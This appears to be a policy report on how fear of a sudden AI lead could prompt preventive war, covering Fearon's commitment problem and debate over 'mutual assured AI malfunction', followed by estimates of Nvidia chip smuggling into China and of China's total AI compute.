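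### Why a state might fight over a future loss

War is wasteful, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both do better by dividing whatever is in dispute without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger may promise not to exploit its strength later, but no court or world government can hold it to that promise, so its rival may prefer to fight before losing the advantage.

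Suppose a rising state and a declining one divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight, the winner keeps the whole prize from then on, but the war destroys a tenth of its value. The rising state has a 20% chance of winning a war in the first period and an 80% chance in the second.

If the declining state attacks at once, it can expect 2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.44. If it waits, it can get at most the entire first-period prize, worth 1. In the second period, the rising state will concede only what the declining state could expect from a war then, which is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.18, so the declining state attacks.

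Both states would prefer a binding agreement to an immediate war if it gave the declining state three-quarters of the prize in each period. The declining state would receive 1.5 in total and the rising state 0.5, compared with the 0.36 the rising state could expect from war. But both states know that the rising state would have a strong incentive to break the agreement in the second period.

If p1 and p2 are the rising state's chances of winning in the two periods, and d is the share of the prize that war destroys, the declining state attacks when

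2(1 − p1)(1 − d) > 1 + (1 − p2)(1 − d)

An attack becomes more attractive as the expected loss of power grows and less attractive as war becomes more destructive. If war destroyed 30% of the prize instead of 10%, attacking would be worth 1.12 and waiting would be worth up to 1.14, so a deal could prevent war.

In Fearon's own version, the periods continue indefinitely and the declining state attacks when

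δ × p2 − p1 > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ (between 0 and 1) is the weight each state gives to the next period relative to the current one. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. A government that cares about the distant future may therefore accept a costly war to prevent a lasting decline.

The attacker in this account fears the peace terms it would have to accept from a stronger rival, rather than an invasion. German leaders had this fear as they watched Russia's army grow before 1914. Powell (2006) found in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power also explain other breakdowns in bargaining, including wars in which each side wants to strike first. If AI leads change slowly, as gradualists expect, governments will have less reason to fight over them.

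A sudden lead in superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, would create an unusually severe commitment problem, because its owner might become so powerful that nobody could punish it for breaking earlier promises. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain such dominance. As one remedy, it considers an AI that refuses to help its owner overpower other nations. Fearon's theory suggests another, since a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving away part of the source of its new strength. For AI, that might mean sharing models or chips, which would be politically difficult in either country.

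### How one report can change the decision

Both states in the example knew that power would shift. Suppose instead that the declining state only suspects it. It thinks there is a probability q that its rival is secretly close to a breakthrough that would raise the rival's chance of winning from 20% to 80%. Otherwise the balance will stay as it is. With war destroying a tenth of the prize again, attacking is still worth 1.44, while waiting is worth at most

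1 + 0.9 × [0.8(1 − q) + 0.2q] = 1.72 − 0.54q

| Estimated chance of a secret breakthrough | Value of attacking | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.44 | 1.50 | Wait |
| 60% | 1.44 | 1.40 | Attack |

The decision changes when the estimate passes about 52%, so an intelligence report that raised it from 40% to 60% would change the decision whether or not the report was correct. The threshold would be lower if the rival offered less than the whole prize in the first period.

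Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied hidden shifts of this kind in *Known Unknowns* (2014). In their model, a state chooses whether to build up its military power. If its rival can easily detect a build-up, the threat of preventive war deters the state from arming, and peace holds. If a build-up is hard to detect, the state may be tempted to complete it in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. The more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely it is to hit a state that was not arming. Debs and Monteiro apply the argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

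Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe added the passage of time in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016). In their model, one state works on a nuclear bomb while another has imperfect intelligence about its efforts and progress. The observer may tolerate the programme while the bomb seems distant, then attack when new intelligence suggests that it is close. The attack can be a mistake even if the observer reasoned well from what it knew.

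In some respects, AI fits these models better than nuclear weapons do, because a better algorithm can't be seen from outside a data centre. Nobody agrees on which AI system would be the dangerous one, whereas success in building a nuclear weapon is recognisable.

Better intelligence could show that a feared project did not exist, but it would not necessarily help, because it could also confirm the fear. Powell observes that states sometimes go to war because they are no longer uncertain, as Britain did in 1939 once it concluded that no acceptable concession would satisfy Hitler. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* predicts that openness about AI capabilities would reduce the risk on balance, but acknowledges that a country might become more worried as it learned more.

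### Which beliefs about AI create the most pressure

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies this literature to AGI. It considers four variables: the expected shift in the balance of power, how well the available means of prevention would work, the downsides of using them, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. Conflict includes excessive demands the rival might make once it was stronger.

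The two-period example assumed that victory would settle the matter for good. An attack on a rival's AI program might only delay it, especially if copies of the model survived elsewhere or the attacker did not know where all the chips were. Hidden chips therefore make a nervous government more afraid of its rival, but they also make an attack less likely to work.

RAND later published a version of the study. As Jack Clark of Anthropic quotes it in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), pressure for a preventive attack is highest "if leaders believe that AGI will cause explosive growth and decisive military advantages" and also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. The pressure falls if AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, because the side behind has time to catch up.

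Burdette and Demelash conclude that the absolute probability of war is low. They also find that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The more likely attacker would therefore be a country that already had AGI and saw a rival about to obtain it. A leader that discovered that the follower had a large uncounted stock of chips might believe it was in that position.

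Clark points out that leaders who do not believe in very powerful AI have little reason to attack over it, so government advisers who persuade them of its importance could make war more likely. Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a similar argument against racing to build superintelligence in *The Manhattan Trap*. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, then the reasons for racing are also reasons to expect a great-power conflict.

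Uncertainty can also restrain governments. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that no state can be confident of winning, because it does not know what its rival has built or stolen, or how new AI weapons would perform in a real war. Its example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation that penetrated critical American infrastructure for years before anyone discovered it. A state in doubt has reason to seek a less risky policy. By the same argument, sudden certainty about the outcome could be dangerous, because a side that was sure it would lose might take extreme measures, even if it was wrong.

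The two ideas are compatible. In the example, doubt kept the peace at 40% but not at 60%. Whether peace holds depends on how far the estimate is from the tipping point and how much a single piece of news can move it.

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how to handle the uncertain period before AGI arrives. Kreps thinks the main danger is prolonged ambiguity about each side's abilities, so faster and more open development might be safer. Brundage answers that racing makes companies and governments neglect safety and security. He also warns that a state might feel an "imperative to strike first" if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Kreps's proposal depends heavily on openness, which competitors have good reasons to avoid. Speed without openness would leave governments less time to check alarming reports.

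### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The best-known proposal for managing these fears would base stability on the threat of preventive sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), respectively an AI safety researcher, a former chief executive of Google and the founder of the data company Scale AI, call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. Under MAIM, a state would not try to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to disable the project.

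Sabotage would probably begin with covert operations, such as cyberattacks that spoil a training run. Hendrycks and colleagues, quoted in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, write that some leaders might consider physical attacks on data centres if these measures failed, though they think such attacks are probably unnecessary. They expect rival powers to end up in MAIM by default, and they think it is worth making more stable.

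In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy breaks the prediction into three premises. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China threatens sabotage, though he notes that the roles could be reversed. The probability of each premise is conditional on the earlier ones being true.

| Premise | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
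| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | about 70% |
| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |

These probabilities multiply to about 25%. They are one analyst's judgements, but they show how a plausible argument can be less likely than not to hold when it depends on several things happening.

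The first premise is entirely about what China expects. Delaney thinks China will probably see danger coming, because it watches American AI closely and progress has been fairly steady. A large algorithmic breakthrough could still surprise it, and it could also miss the danger because a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China may have no time to respond if AI advances very suddenly, though the United States may never gain a decisive lead if AI advances slowly enough.

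The second premise is doubtful because China would fear retaliation, and because there is no clear point at which an AI project becomes intolerable. The United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time without ever giving China an obvious reason to act. Delaney replies that vague limits can still deter. For example, Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft. China could also begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would show where its limits lay and leave time to negotiate.

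The third depends on whether Washington takes the threat seriously, and China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action. China might help its case by offering to restrain its own AI in return. But Delaney notes that if Washington did expect sabotage followed by an American retreat, its best strategy might be to avoid racing visibly, so the threat could encourage the kind of secret advance it was meant to discourage. He thinks a lasting arrangement would need reliable ways to check what each side was doing, because otherwise both would be tempted to break out of it first.

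### Objections to deterrence by sabotage

Michael Mazarr of RAND, who wrote *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that either country could carry out the threat. Hundreds of AI-related sites would be targets, and he thinks neither side could hit them all in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A side that reached superintelligence before it was attacked might also be able to block the attack. He also thinks MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Peace then rested on each side's ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM would have each side constantly ready to attack first. With no agreed threshold for an attack, both would watch each other with near-paranoia, in what he and two colleagues called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

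His objection about targets applies most strongly to a campaign to destroy an entire AI industry. Sabotaging one critical training run would be a much smaller task, though the attacker would have to know which run was critical.

Mazarr proposes a "Resilient Equilibrium" in which the two countries would publicly promise not to attack each other's AI projects, improve their intelligence about each other, keep investing so that neither fell far behind, and make their infrastructure harder to disrupt. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, and he expects leaders to see this clearly enough to stay calm. But he accepts that leaders who believed a sudden and decisive advantage was coming might act dangerously even if they were wrong.

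In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also argue that the race is risky because states expect the first country with AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their Rideout strategy calls for defences and a sturdier AI industry, and draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry between the superpowers. A government that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough has less reason to act on the first report of one. Burdette and Demelash likewise recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity, which would make an attack harder to carry out and less effective.

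Nuclear weapons may already provide much of this reassurance. Fearon argues in his contribution to the 2025 collection that AGI is unlikely to let any state safely destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and isolate its command systems from outside networks, and the attacker could never test its whole plan in advance. This weakens the case for preventive war because the follower has less to fear from the leader's AI, and an attack on either country could lead to nuclear retaliation. Nuclear deterrence gives much less protection against cyberattacks and deniable sabotage, which look less risky than war but could still escalate.

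### Chips for Washington, models for Beijing

The two governments have different reasons to doubt their estimates of the lead. Washington's estimate depends heavily on its count of Chinese chips, which may be too low. Beijing can assume that American companies have enormous computing power, and has more reason to worry about unreleased models like Anthropic's.

Washington and Beijing would also have different options after a discovery. Washington could respond to a hidden cluster with tighter export controls or sabotage. Beijing could do less about a finished model, because destroying the data centre would not remove copies held elsewhere. It could try to steal the model, but Delaney points out that China might still have too little computing power to compete.

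Mazarr writes that, for now, most reports suggest Chinese experts do not expect a moment of severe strategic disadvantage, while American officials believe they are ahead and can stay there. This confidence lowers the risk of a preventive attack today, but either side could change its view sharply if it found it had misjudged the other. CNAS notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, where each side could ask about the other's capabilities. Inspecting Chinese chips could tell Washington much of what it wants to know about China's computing power. But American companies would have to disclose what their unreleased models can do to answer Beijing's questions, and what they disclosed might be alarming.

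## How many AI chips have been smuggled into China

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The most detailed public estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The American lab xAI had roughly the same amount of computing power at the time.

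Epoch AI's ratios suggest that China had acquired roughly 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and its own factories. Smuggled chips would therefore make up about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the interval and more than half at the high end. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China. It excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which is generally legal.

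### How the trade grew

The United States tightened its October 2022 chip controls a year later. An early study, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, found that smuggling was happening "to a limited extent" but might grow. By summer 2024, American newspapers were finding 70 to 100 sellers of restricted chips in China. Selling them is legal there, so dealers can advertise.

In April 2025, the US government also began requiring licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Over the next three months, smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to the *Financial Times*.

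### Counting chips as they leave

One of Epoch AI's two methods starts with diversion, the point at which chips leave the lawful supply chain. Epoch AI collected twelve cases from indictments and press investigations, leaving out attempts known to have failed. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The smallest case involves a college student and six chips, while two cases account for nearly 90% of the H100e total: one linked to the American server maker Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and one involving Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000).

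The total may be too high, since most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. It may also be far too low, since some smuggling escapes notice. Epoch AI corrects for both:

total smuggled = (chips in known cases × share that really reached China) ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light

The median result is 530,000 H100e and the median detection rate is about 25%, so the first correction must leave roughly 130,000 H100e. Holding that number fixed shows how much depends on the detection rate:

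| Share of smuggling detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 million |
| 25% | 520,000 |
| 50% | 260,000 |
| 80% | 160,000 |

Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI uses a 90% interval of 10 to 80% (one of its notes gives 10 to 60%), based partly on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

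The comparison is loose because tax authorities audit people routinely, whereas few officials inspect foreign data centres. The true rate could therefore be near the bottom of the range. But a scheme worth billions of dollars also leaves many invoices, which make it easier to detect. The diversion method gives a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e, with all its uncertainties included.

### Counting chips on sale

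The resale method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells, then adds an allowance for companies that smuggle chips in for themselves. If 75 dealers each sold 2,000 chips in a year, and dealers handled 82% of the trade (Epoch AI's median), the total would be 75 × 2,000 ÷ 0.82, or about 183,000 chips.

The real inputs are much less certain. Epoch AI allows for 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when fewer reports included a count. Each dealer could have sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year. For the months of the H20 ban, the upper limit rises to 40,000 a year, because the *Financial Times* reported that one dealer, Gate of the Era, had sold almost $400 million worth in that time. A few dealers of that size would sell more chips than dozens of small ones combined. The resulting estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000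 to 2.3 million.

To combine the methods, Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two distributions, giving more weight to diversion. When one draw is too high, the other is often too low, so the average varies less than either. The combined interval therefore starts at 290,000, although both methods allow for lower figures. This narrowing is justified only if the two methods make unrelated errors, but five cases appear in both sets of evidence. It is also unclear how many of the servers the *Financial Times* found on sale came from the alleged Supermicro scheme. A more cautious range would be roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

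### Why agreement between estimates is weak evidence

Two other public estimates are similar. In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They simulated two routes. On one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them to China. On the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, order large volumes directly from server builders or chip makers, and send a portion to China.

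They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though the authors call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, projected the 2024 figure forward through 2025. Epoch AI converted the estimates into a common unit:

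| | 2024 (H100e) | 2025 (H100e) | Total through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS for 2024, ChinaTalk for 2025 | 103,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| 90% interval | 13,000–599,000 | 176,000–565,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |
| 90% interval | 64,000–419,000 | 189,000–1.29 million | 294,000–1.59 million |

Epoch AI's total is 47% higher in H100e but only 23% higher in number of chips, so much of the disagreement is about which chips smugglers carried. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer and faster Blackwell generation.

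These three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI took both its range for sales per dealer and its 2024 range for the number of dealers from CNAS. All three rely heavily on the same few newspaper investigations. If those reporters happened to meet unusually large dealers, or believed dealers' boasts, every estimate would be too high. The estimates could also all be too low if the biggest buyers never used dealers.

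### Could the chips form one hidden cluster?

The bottom of Epoch AI's interval, 290,000 smuggled H100e, would be enough for nearly three of the secret 100,000-chip sites that *How to Catch a GPU* considered difficult but possible to conceal. But the chips arrived in separate batches. One dealer told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and a secret project would need about 400 orders of that size to fill one site. It would be much easier to take over the output of one or two very large smuggling schemes.

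Even if the high estimates are right, China has less computing power than the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which leaves smuggled chips out of its count for China, says that smuggling seems unlikely to supply the millions of chips needed to close much of the gap with the big American cloud companies. Smuggling could still matter a great deal to a single training run, which needs only a small part of a country's chips.

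### Supermicro

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers to China. The alleged scheme began around October 2023. According to the indictment, as Epoch AI quotes it, a front company bought far more servers than it could store or use, and third-party brokers sent most of them on to China.

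The indictment says explicitly that $510 million worth of hardware reached China in April and May 2025. At the average price in the case, that is about 29,000 H100e, a fifth of the 141,000 that Epoch AI lists for the case. Epoch AI assumes in its model that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of hardware reached China.

One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (Freifeld, 2026, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The co-founder, Wally Liaw, denies the charges. His trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Patel also describes surveillance footage that allegedly shows Sun and another man removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting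 them on dummy servers to fool inspectors. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a smuggling scheme existed, but it does not establish how many servers reached China.

### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker. It began as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips worth $4.6 billion between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia counted the hardware at Megaspeed's data centres, it found the equivalent of about 86,000. The estimate includes Megaspeed only because of the 50,000 missing chips. They may have gone to China, but some could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site that the count left out. Epoch AI therefore assumes that anywhere from none to all of them reached China.

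The Commerce Department began looking into Megaspeed in 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. The case became a public scandal in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. The board reinstated him less than two weeks later. On 17 November, the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department commented on the open investigation, which is unusual. The Justice Department is leading a criminal inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

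The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other firms on its trade blacklist on 23 November, citing a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting chips. The department does not say in the rule that any diversion took place, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and as of 11 November nobody had reported charges against it or Nvidia, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

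If Megaspeed turned out to have all its chips, the total for known cases would fall from 282,000 to 171,000 H100e. The estimate would fall by less, because full diversion is already the extreme case in the model.

### A gap in the trade figures

Customs records provide a check that depends much less on journalists and prosecutors. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which summarises an analysis from September 2026. The direction of the gap is consistent with smuggling, because an exporter in Malaysia has good reason to hide restricted chips, while the importer has broken no Chinese law and can declare them.

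There are also innocent explanations for the gap. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn and Supermicro assemble servers in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to TrendForce (2025). Customs offices usually record imports by the country where they were made and exports by the last destination known when the goods leave. If a dealer in Singapore buys a Malaysian-built server and later resells it to China, China may record an import from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded an export to Singapore. Many servers also contain no restricted chips. Differences in valuation and timing could add to the gap, but they are unlikely to explain a sixfold difference on their own.

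If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of smuggled AI servers at the average price in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100e would have passed through one country, more than half the low end of Epoch AI's interval. Adding this figure to the known cases could count some servers twice.

Malaysia received enough chips to make this possible. It imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs, the processors Nvidia sells for AI, in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). But technology companies were also rapidly building data centres there, so the imports alone are poor evidence of smuggling.

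### Prosecutions and Chinese-owned buyers

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that in four federal cases since 2025, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips moved by much the same route, through shell companies and with false paperwork. In one prosecution from August 2025, two people allegedly used a company in El Monte, California, to export chips worth tens of millions of dollars (Bloomberg Law, *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach*, 2025).

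Procurement records also show that Chinese universities on the American blacklist obtained Nvidia chips (Yang, 2026, *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*). C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates sanctions evasion, found a consistent pattern of chip movement in six months of government records, and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the volume of diverted chips. Such records help confirm that smuggled chips reach users, but they give little idea of the total size of the trade.

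In November 2026, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) drew attention to buyers that are legally American but Chinese-owned. Faisal (2026) summarises the findings in *CBS Investigation*. RiCloud AI, in San Jose, belongs to a Shenzhen-based company and became an Nvidia partner about ten weeks after it was incorporated. It agreed to lease 300 advanced servers for $120 million to a Taiwanese firm previously known for importing whisky. The other company, the server maker Aivres, is not on the American blacklist, but its Chinese parent, Inspur, has been since March 2023. Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, including about $3 billion in computers with Blackwell chips.

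The American government has accused neither company of wrongdoing, as AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes. Asia Times reports that the Aivres servers ultimately served Chinese customers, but a Chinese company can legally rent a server that stays in Malaysia. Megaspeed also bought its Nvidia hardware through Aivres, according to APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, so adding the two firms' totals would count some chips twice. The investigation shows how many chips pass through companies with Chinese owners, but not how many entered China.

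On 3 December, CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) quoted a source as saying that smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and that investigators had turned to the FBI. If this is right, the public cases leave out some smuggling the government knew about as well as what it never detected, which favours the higher estimates.

All these estimates also stop at the end of 2025, and nobody has published a comparable one for 2026. Smuggling may have slowed that year, because prosecutors disrupted several large operations and Washington approved chips for legal sale to Chinese companies. *For Compliance Teams* (Kenyon, 2026) reports that nearly 900,000 were approved between December 2025 and May 2026.

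### What would narrow the range

Resolving the two large cases would improve the estimate fastest. Liaw's trial may show how many of the servers prosecutors can trace to China, and an audit of Megaspeed's sites could account for the missing 50,000 chips. Fifteen security and AI policy specialists have asked the Justice Department to examine what Nvidia knew about smuggling, according to *DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026). Nvidia's sales and inspection records would help refine the estimate whatever they showed about the company's conduct.

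For future sales, CNAS proposes software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China, a requirement to notify the government whenever a controlled chip changes hands, and rewards for whistleblowers. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in 2025, would require location checks. It is one of several bills that Congress may attach to the year-end defence legislation, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). These checks would do little to find older chips that lack the software.

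Investigators could also measure the detection rate directly instead of using the rate for tax evasion. If they recorded the serial numbers of 1,000 smuggled chips in China and found that 250 came from schemes they already knew about, that would suggest they detect about a quarter of the trade. The sample would have to cover private buyers as well as dealers, and Nvidia and the server makers would have to identify each chip's first purchaser. It would be better to read the numbers from the chips than from the stickers, given what prosecutors say happened with the hair dryer.

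## Stockpiled, home-made and rented chips

Smuggling gets the most attention, but it is probably not China's largest source of computing power. Chinese companies also import some foreign chips legally, use chips designed at home and rent machines abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates each source up to roughly the end of 2025:

| Source | Median (H100e) | 90% interval |
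|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The low and high ends of the interval for the total match the sums of the four low ends and the four high ends. The total would reach either limit only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors are unrelated, a 90% interval would be narrower, perhaps 2.2 to 4 million.

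ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute Chinese companies need to train and serve their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The two calculations were independent, but with errors this large, such close agreement must be partly luck. ChinaTalk is confident only of the order of magnitude.

A reader of the article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese government official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (10^15 operations a second each) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if the official meant 16-bit operations, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China. It is half as much if he meant 8-bit operations. Neither reading suggests ChinaTalk missed a large stock, though a government hiding chips would be unlikely to mention them in a speech.

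### Why one count finds 5% and another 14%

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the world's leading AI chips at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's total is 14% of the roughly 20 million H100e in the world. Most of the difference comes from what each counts as Chinese. Epoch AI counts Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China, and leaves out smuggled and rented ones. ChinaTalk's own figures give a similar share under that definition:

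| What counts as Chinese | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| All AI chips in China | 1.82 million | 9% |
| All AI chips in China, plus rented ones | 2.84 million | 14% |

The middle row is also close to the 10% that Epoch AI gets from customs records. The 14% figure best describes what Chinese companies can use in normal times, and the 9% figure best describes what they could still use if foreign owners stopped renting to them. Chips rented from American companies are also included in the American total, so adding ChinaTalk's figure to a count of American-owned chips would count those chips twice.

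Measuring in H100e understates how useful some of the legally imported chips are. Nearly half of the legal imports' computing power comes from about 1.5 million H20s, each with only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed. But the H20 moves data to and from memory very quickly and, according to ChinaTalk, is arguably better than an H100 for running models. China may therefore be able to run more AI researchers than you would expect from its H100e total, even if it cannot train a larger model.

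### Home-made chips and the memory they need

Huawei accounts for about three-quarters of the computing power of Chinese-designed chips. Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller firms make the rest. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million of its Ascend AI chips in 2026, with a combined computing power of about 880,000 H100e. That is less than 4% of the roughly 23 million H100e that Nvidia will produce, and no more than 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each is roughly a seventh as fast.

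The gap is probably wider in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips with help from Huawei engineers, but could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips.

Memory limits Huawei's output more than processors do. An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory dies. The HBM sits beside the logic dies and supplies them with data through thousands of tiny connections. With slower memory, the logic dies would be idle much of the time. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if they used all their suitable capacity for them. But China's main memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity.

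Epoch AI's forecast for 2026 shows how Huawei works around the shortage. The last column uses approximate speeds for each chip:

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

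Huawei designed the 950PR for processing prompts, which depends less on fast memory than generating answers does. Only about 490,000 H100-equivalents of the year's output have high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and little of that memory is Chinese.

### What Huawei stored before the controls

Huawei obtained both dies and memory from abroad while it could. American and Taiwanese controls bar TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei, so Huawei ordered them through intermediaries. Blablová and Rahman (2025) report in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that TSMC made and shipped an estimated 2 million or more Ascend dies to Huawei shell companies. Huawei bought about $500 million worth of silicon wafers in 2024 through one intermediary, the Chinese firm Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. TSMC says it followed the rules, and it stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter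 to the authorities. An Ascend 910C contains two dies, so 2 million dies would be enough for a million chips, before losses in assembly.

Chinese companies also bought about 13 million HBM stacks in the last months of 2024, before American controls on that memory took effect. Epoch AI's assumptions allow a rough check on how many are left:

- Huawei received 80% of the stacks, or 10.4 million.
- It made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs with eight each. One chip in five failed in assembly, so this used about 7.6 million stacks.
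- The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, after the same losses.

Epoch AI raises the last figure to 430,000 because smuggled memory probably replaced some of the stockpile in 2025. It assumes that Huawei will use up the rest of the stockpile in 2026, but nobody outside China has inspected the warehouses. If Huawei made fewer chips than analysts think, it has more memory left. But a teardown of Huawei's 910C chip found Samsung and SK Hynix memory, so the company has certainly used some foreign HBM.

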